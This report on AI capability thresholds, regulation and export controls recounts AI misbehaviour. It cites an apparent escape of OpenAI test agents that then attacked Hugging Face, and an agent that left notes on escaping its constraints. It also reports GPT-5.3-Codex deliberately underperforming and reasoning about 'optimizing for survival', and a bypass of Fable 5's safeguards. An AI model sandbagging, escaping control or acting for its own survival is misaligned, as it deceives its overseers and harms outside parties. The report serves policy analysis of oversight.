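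In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An official could settle this allegation more easily than the first, since it depends largely on whether the promised documents exist.

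California sued OpenAI on November 16 over a different matter. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state had opened a formal investigation into the attack while monitoring compliance across the industry, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

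The state based its case on older, more general laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum.

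One likely reason is that SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed, and nobody was in this attack. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake.

The lawsuit nonetheless overlaps with the Midas complaint, since the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. No court has yet tested these allegations.

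The July attack showed that models used inside a company can harm outsiders, which is the kind of danger the disputed safeguards were meant to address. But it involved later, experimental models, so it provides little evidence about how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was and does not prove that the Midas Project was right in February.

### The European route

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the duties that follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Companies can refuse, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply by other means.

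Under the Code, a score becomes a duty in roughly this order:

1. The developer assesses four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It defines tiers of risk, preferably in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. It also describes the safeguards that each tier needs.
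3. It tests the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards, restricts the model or keeps it off the market.
5. It sends the results and its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, usually by the time of release.

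Developers still set the tiers, but they have to defend their reasoning to an official who can ask for more evidence. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the AI Office could have asked OpenAI what safety margin it allowed when it relied on substitute tests for autonomy, which is a better question than what an unclear sentence in the framework meant.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, so it could not have fined anyone in February. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance.

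In a letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains no such general exemption.

### What Anthropic's capability levels now require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have the most automatic thresholds of any large developer's policy. In the first version, published in 2023, the company promised to pause training if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. It also wanted warning tests that a model would fail well before it had that capability, and aimed for a sixfold margin, measured in computing power.

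Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, tied each capability threshold to a required standard of safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as if the model were above it, while other companies could treat this precaution as optional. Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, which got the stricter safeguards even though the company had not determined that the model needed them.

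In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop automatically and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, still has capability thresholds but relies heavily on the company's periodic risk reports.

Suppose a model reaches a threshold for biological weapons three months before the right safeguards are ready. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have had to withhold the model or find a stopgap that was just as protective. Under version 3.4, it could release the model if it was willing to defend that choice in a risk report. It might well decide to wait, but that would depend on its own judgment of the risks and benefits.

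Anthropic defended the change by arguing that tests seldom give a clear answer near a threshold, and that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. The first claim has some support, since the results for both Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were unclear. The second is a prediction about how competitors will behave. Critics can reply that a commitment matters most when it is hardest to keep, and that a company that has promised only to explain itself can hardly ever break its word. SB 53 makes this problem worse, because a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk.

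In December 2025, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, for which the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold, so a regulator who checked only that policy would miss this coverage.

### Do developers work around their own thresholds?

It is natural to suspect AI developers of keeping their scores just under the thresholds, because the same company writes the test, marks it and bears the consequences. In France, an unusual number of firms have exactly 49 employees, since several labour rules start at 50. If AI developers did the same, their scores would cluster just below the thresholds. Nobody can check for this yet, because there are so few models, the tests change constantly and companies often do not publish their thresholds.

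OpenAI replaced its set of hacking puzzles in July 2025 and has added simulated networks several times since, including four for GPT-5.3-Codex. Harder tests can keep a model under a fixed pass mark. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 10 of the 11 older networks, or 91 percent, but the four new ones lowered its overall score to 80 percent. OpenAI still gave it the High label, so in this case the harder tests did not help the company avoid it. OpenAI also counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes the label more likely.

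There is better evidence that companies adjust the duties. OpenAI published its narrower reading of the framework on the day it released the first model that the broader reading would have covered. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic applied its stricter security standard to Opus 4, it changed the standard so that it no longer had to cover some employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Both companies disclosed what they had done. The timing shows that each examined its obligations closely as they came due, which a conscientious company would also do. Proof of bad faith would have to come from internal records, such as a message in which someone proposes a new definition because the model has failed the old one.

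Companies may also be tempted to overrate a model's risk. A "High" cyber rating is good publicity for a security product, and some people accused Mythos's developer of exaggerating its risk for publicity. But the rating made GPT-5.3-Codex harder to sell, at least at first, because OpenAI delayed full developer access.

A model can score too low without any human arranging it, and a threshold is useless if the model can stay under it on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex deliberately underperformed, though only occasionally, on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment.

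### Possible remedies and their costs

A developer could publish its definitions, tests and pass marks before it tests a model, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see the data. OpenAI would then have had to decide what long-range autonomy meant, and how to measure it, before it knew whether the result would bring expensive obligations. But cyber tests go out of date within months, so a company stuck with last year's test might learn nothing. Publishing too much detail also helps future models train on the answers. A workable compromise would let developers change a test at any time but require them to run the old version alongside the new one for one more release. This would roughly double the testing for that release, a small expense for OpenAI but a larger one for a start-up.

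Reporting the uncertainty would cost much less. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench three times on 34 flaws, for 102 attempts in all. The older model's 87 percent is about 89 successes and the newer model's 90 percent is about 92. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is its test of consistency. If the pass mark lay between the two scores, three attempts out of 102 separated a pass from a fail. The usual formula for sampling error is

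margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.90 and n = 102, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the newer model's true rate could plausibly be from 84 to 96 percent. This range is probably too narrow, because repeated attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

A cautious developer could start its safeguards at the bottom of that range instead of waiting for the pass mark. It would then catch more of the dangerous models but also restrict more harmless ones, which customers would notice. When OpenAI tried the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only 24 percent of the model responses it flagged belonged in the risky categories. A margin of error also doesn't cover the bigger doubt about how well success on 34 web flaws predicts success in attacking a bank.

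Separate labels for confirmed and precautionary classifications would remove the confusion that Altman's post created. "High, confirmed" and "High, not ruled out" could require the same safeguards while showing investors and officials how strong the evidence is. But developers might keep the weaker label indefinitely, because a company that never has to confirm a result has little reason to pay for a test that might confirm it, especially if the confirmed label attracts lawsuits. An expiry date on the weaker label would help. After, say, three months, the developer would have to produce evidence that the model is below the threshold or accept the confirmed label. Such a deadline is sometimes realistic. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

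Penalties are the hardest part. If OpenAI had decided in February that GPT-5.3-Codex fell just short of High, the Midas Project would have had no complaint under this part of the framework. The complaint arose because OpenAI cautiously applied the High label and then was less careful about meeting its requirements.

Penalties could discourage caution. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is over a threshold. Releasing such a model without safeguards would cost the company 10 units, and safeguards that prevent the loss cost 2. Classifying the model as over the threshold avoids an expected loss of 3 at a cost of 2, so the developer does it. If that classification also brings an expected 1.5 in fines and legal fees, the total cost rises to 3.5. The developer then has a reason to find that the model is slightly under the threshold, which would leave the public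 without the safeguards or the warning.

Private lawsuits add to this pressure. On November 12, four advocacy groups prepared a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings at length, including a passage on insurance from Anthropic's prospectus, and includes the comment that the companies "are not wrong", so a lawyer reading it would advise a client to say less about risks.

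Immunity for every precautionary label would go too far, because a company could then apply the label and ignore the duties. It would be better to also penalize companies that fail to apply a label when the evidence calls for one. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 0.5 would make caution the better choice again. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy already contained the necessary rule, that a developer must treat a model as over the threshold unless it can show otherwise. Breaking such a rule would violate SB 53, but SB 53 lets developers write their own rules, so a company can avoid the penalty by leaving this one out. Legislators would have to require it of every developer.

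The developer still judges its own evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex, consists of insiders. Irregular, the British institute and the US government's center all tested the model, but none had a vote on its rating. Giving an outside body the final decision would address the conflict of interest directly. It would also slow releases, expose secret test material to more people, and depend on a small pool of experts, many of whom work for the developers or hope to. An auditor paid by the developer has a motive to be lenient. A government agency answers to politicians, and if it relies on a classified benchmark like the federal government's, outsiders can't check its decisions.

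A narrower version would avoid most of these drawbacks. The developer would keep running the tests and applying the labels, and an outside referee would rule only on disputes about what a framework requires. The GPT-5.3-Codex case needed someone independent to read one passage of the framework and decide, before the release, whether the substitute tests for autonomy were good enough, which required no new experiments.

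## How governments have acted on capability findings

US federal officials have acted on models' hacking abilities without a published framework like the one both sides could point to in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set a secret threshold for such abilities. Ten days later, with no threshold announced, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models.

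### The order of June 2

Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls for a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the US National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, sets the level above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The two sides can also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, after the officials' 30 days, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

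All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorize any mandatory license or pre-approval. Designation alone therefore does not require a developer to do anything, whereas OpenAI's High label commits the company to safeguards. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. They advise developers to start arranging security clearances for the staff who would deal with the classified tests.

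The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon would not qualify a model, however alarming its scores.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies met their August 1 deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies three days later. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, although the order had called for designing the framework with developers.

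The White House does not plan to publish the framework and will show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A company that wasn't invited would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

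The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to the British AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

The public may also see fewer results from the government's own testers. The administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report.

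### How Fable 5 disappeared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. By June 12, officials had been shown a way to bypass the safeguards. That day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

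Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m. The error message recommended the older Claude Opus 4.8.

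Access came back in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 (strong safeguards) | Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Approved for certain US organizations |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| July 1 | Available worldwide | Available again, with talks continuing about wider partner access |

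Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, which makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model. The organizations approved on June 26 operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the government had vetted them, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The second letter also let those organizations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, use Mythos 5, so within two weeks nationality was no longer decisive.

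### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had never sent one nearly this broad.

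Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

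Both grounds are open to challenge. People who use Fable 5 over the internet send and receive text, but the model never leaves the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as Canada.

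Commerce might have avoided some of these problems by putting AI models on its public list of controlled items. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, that route was unlikely because the Trump administration had itself withdrawn the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

The government's worry was easier to defend than its legal theory. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, so a court may never decide whether they were legal.

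### The terms of return

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. The second condition is very open-ended.

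Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with, and computing power for their research, and to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them.

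None of these published terms includes a score. Anthropic did not have to make the model worse at hacking or show that its ability fell below some level. The company complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### Three accounts of why it happened

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, saying the company did not take the request for a fix seriously enough and that dealing with Anthropic had created a lack of trust (FOX Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several sources told FOX Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the June order. On this account, Anthropic could have avoided export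 controls by engaging more seriously.

The two sides disagree even about the phone calls. The official's side says Anthropic claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The same source says officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

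Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the bypass was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

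BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

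When the controls ended, Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This appears to conflict with Kessler's answer. If Anthropic is right, the government's technical experts thought highly of the same safeguards that had supposedly made the model too risky. Both can be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a flaw. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting the praise, and CAISI has published no assessment to check it against.

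Critics suspect that the export controls were politically motivated. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two were still in court over it. Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes the controls as part of a wider pattern of using federal power against the president's enemies. However, Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

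OpenAI's experience that month is the best evidence against a purely political explanation, because it shows that the administration was worried about more than one company's models. OpenAI had signed a contract for classified military work just after Anthropic's negotiations with the department broke down. Yet on June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman called "bad news" for users. Officials approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

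Still, the government sent OpenAI a request but gave Anthropic an order. The difference may reflect hostility toward Anthropic, or simply the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. The most telling evidence is that an official cited a lack of trust, which amounts to admitting that the relationship affected the decision. The security concern was probably real, and the bad relationship probably made the response harsher. It is much harder to say whether the relationship was bad because of Anthropic's conduct in June or its quarrel with the Pentagon.

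### Is the voluntary process still voluntary?

Conner argues that the government now has a de facto licensing system. Kessler nearly agreed when he told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that departs from the process in the June order. Developers can decline to show the government their models, but they know what happened to Fable 5.

This account is persuasive about developers' incentives but less so about the law. According to another article in Just Security, the administration could not have lawfully imposed a permit system without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly stop one that lacked it. But a court can act only if somebody sues. The company that sued over Fable 5 was a customer, and a developer that will need the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue.

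Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Some European lawmakers described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

### Test records as evidence of what a developer knew

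State officials have also used test records to argue about what a developer knew before an incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the attorneys general of 15 states told Sam Altman in an August 3 letter that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks" before the attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The attorneys general took their evidence from press reports. In one case, an AI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data because so many evaluations ran at once. All of this is more useful to a prosecutor than a capability score. Records of loose constraints and missing monitors suggest that a model might get out, whereas a high hacking score shows that it could break into a company if it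 did.

The letter told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of hacking evaluations, any earlier unauthorized intrusions, the rules for keeping tests safe, and any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards. The complaints and recommendations could be the most damaging. An employee's email asking for more monitoring, followed by a manager's refusal, would show that the company had considered the danger and accepted it. If OpenAI destroyed such records, a court could penalize it for that alone.

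California made the argument in court on November 16. In its complaint, the Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI would have known about any signs it ignored, but it may only have been careless if it missed them. The internal records should show which happened.

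The state also compares OpenAI's records with its public statements. It says OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, yet learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. An evaluation log can therefore support a claim of deception even if OpenAI promptly published an accurate score for the model.

Dangerous-capability tests normally run without safeguards, and a developer that left them on could be accused of hiding the danger. This weakens the state's complaint that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards during experiments, as well as the similar objection from the 15 attorneys general, who stress that the test ran without the usual filters. The state has a stronger complaint about the test environment. Removing a model's refusals makes it more important to contain the model and watch it closely, and OpenAI evidently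 did neither well enough.

Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports OpenAI's response that it had improved safety since the summer. Those improvements may affect whether a court needs to order changes, but they don't answer the allegation about what the company knew in July.

A developer that classifies a model as a precaution may write that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. A lawyer could use that statement as evidence that the company had considered the possibility, but not that anyone expected an escape.

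The 15 attorneys general went further and demanded that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it runs them safely. Taken literally, this would halt the tests needed to tell whether a model has crossed the developer's own cyber threshold. It would also leave the company less able to prepare for the NSA's benchmark. A narrower demand, that OpenAI run such tests only on machines with no route to the internet, would have addressed the danger while sacrificing much less knowledge.

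Developers may respond to demands to preserve records by testing less or writing less down, since those demands only cover records that exist. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 limit this risk by pushing large developers to test and to explain their methods. A company that released a powerful model without testing its ability to hack would also have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

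### What officials weighed besides the score

The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was equally capable when Anthropic released it, when Commerce blocked it and when Commerce lifted the controls. Officials were no less impressed by what such models can do. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But the filter and Anthropic's commitments had changed, and so, presumably, had how far officials trusted the company to keep those commitments.

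The legal tools available also influenced how officials read the findings. Commerce had export law, so it treated a flaw in a safeguard as a foreign-access problem and wrote a rule about nationality that the company could not apply. California had laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, so it described similar hacking ability as a danger to residents and a subject of misleading claims. Neither needed a threshold to act. California could cite an actual attack, while Commerce acted on what might happen.

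Some discretion is unavoidable, because a score doesn't show who will use a model or how well its safeguards will hold. Tech Policy Press proposes treating any capability threshold as a first screen. Officials would then consider other evidence, including how the developer plans to release the model, how many people it will reach, what changed after its initial training, and any reported incidents. Commerce seems to have done something close to this with Fable 5, but outsiders couldn't see the criteria or how officials weighed them.

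Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a modest improvement. Once BIS has identified the technical features of a model that concern it, it could publish them in a temporary category that export law already provides for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which features were likely to raise concerns. Outsiders could also check whether companies with similar models were treated alike, which is the evidence most needed to settle the argument about politics.

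## What the results tell customers about reliability

A high dangerous-capability score is weak evidence that a model will do ordinary tasks reliably, which is what most customers need from it. Officials are concerned with whether the model can do something dangerous even once.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Take a model that succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts at a task, and assume that each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who can try ten times will succeed at least once with probability

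1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97.2 percent.

A customer who needs five correct results in a row will get them with probability

0.3⁵ = 0.24 percent.

A developer could truthfully report that a model solves a task 97 percent of the time when it gets ten attempts, even if the model would fail seven times out of ten for a company that used it unsupervised and gave it only one attempt.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same things. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

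A model with a 30 percent average score could, in the extreme case, always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the other seven. Ten attempts at a task would be no better than one, and the chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task would be 30 percent. Many customers could accept that model, since they could learn from a short trial which tasks to give it. A model that solves every task 30 percent of the time has the same average score, so a buyer also needs the results for each task.

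Customers can tolerate more unreliability when a model's results are quick to check. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand and the model gets it right 30 percent of the time. Checking every result and redoing the failures takes the checking time plus 42 minutes on average, so the model saves time only if a check takes less than 18 minutes. An exploit is quick to check because it either gets into the target system or doesn't, but a summary of a long contract may take nearly as long to check as to write.

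Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the argument that a system with a 50 percent success rate is transformative for researchers who review the output and keep what works, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to its customers. The same passage puts the success rate needed for autonomous commercial use between 95 and 99.9 percent, depending on the field.

### Easy questions, asked many times

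Google researchers have measured how far consistency falls behind single-try accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but test the same skill. The researchers kept an original only if at least three out of four people answered it correctly without tools.

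Researchers asked 18 models every question six times and used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries out of four, which takes 16 correct answers. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a group right scores 33 percent for that group instead of 100 percent, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the missed question avoid the wrong one.

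The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistency, the same five averaged 86 percent.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16 correct if mistakes were purely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
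| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The last column is the single-try rate raised to the 16th power. Every model does much better than that, because its mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which a customer would probably notice in a trial. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and a trial that asks each question once can easily miss them.

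Small differences in accuracy also become larger when consistency is measured. Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on consistency. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures because the questions are harmless. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of the time, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. When OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities, it counts a refusal as if the model had completed the task. Refusing can therefore make a model look more dangerous in one test and less reliable in another.

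The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they gave the models no tools, so the 86 percent average isn't an estimate of how often these models go wrong in an office. Misread pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a firm that works only with text should expect fewer failures. People answered about 91 percent of the original questions correctly.

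The results are better evidence about how models compare. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the research group Epoch AI's general capability index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Yet they are almost 19 points apart on consistency. Capability still matters, since each company's larger models were usually more consistent than its smaller ones.

### What METR's time horizon measures

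METR's time horizon is probably the best-known capability measure that people mistake for a measure of reliability. METR prioritizes time horizon measurements when they help assess the risks of autonomous AI systems, but many people know the measure from a chart of AI progress.

To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the expert's time, t:

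log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t)

Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how quickly its performance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent time horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times out of five.

The tasks a model completes half the time can be much longer than those it completes more reliably. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Extending the curve through those two points gives less than four minutes at 95 percent and about half a minute at 99 percent.

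METR does not publish figures for such high success rates. In a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January, Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, explains that a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. METR had roughly 230 tasks in total. Even the 80 percent figure is uncertain, since METR (2026) found in March that using other reasonable curves could double the 80 percent horizons of recent models and cut their 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. GPT-5's half a minute is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly task length shrinks as a customer demands more reliability.

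People outside research often leave out the success rate. After METR updated its chart in November, Faisal (2026) used the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A manager could reasonably take that to mean the model will finish a week-long project when asked. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph".

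Kwa corrects several misreadings of the time horizon. It measures how much human labour a task would take, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish faster. A company also can't hand over every task shorter than the time horizon, since some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98 percent. The figures are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours.

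Results on software tasks do not carry over directly to other work. Kwa reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. The human times are also misleading because METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers. An employee who already knows the company's code would be much faster.

Even comparisons of models' time horizons need care. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

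METR has tried to bring its tests closer to real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, which adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the best models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

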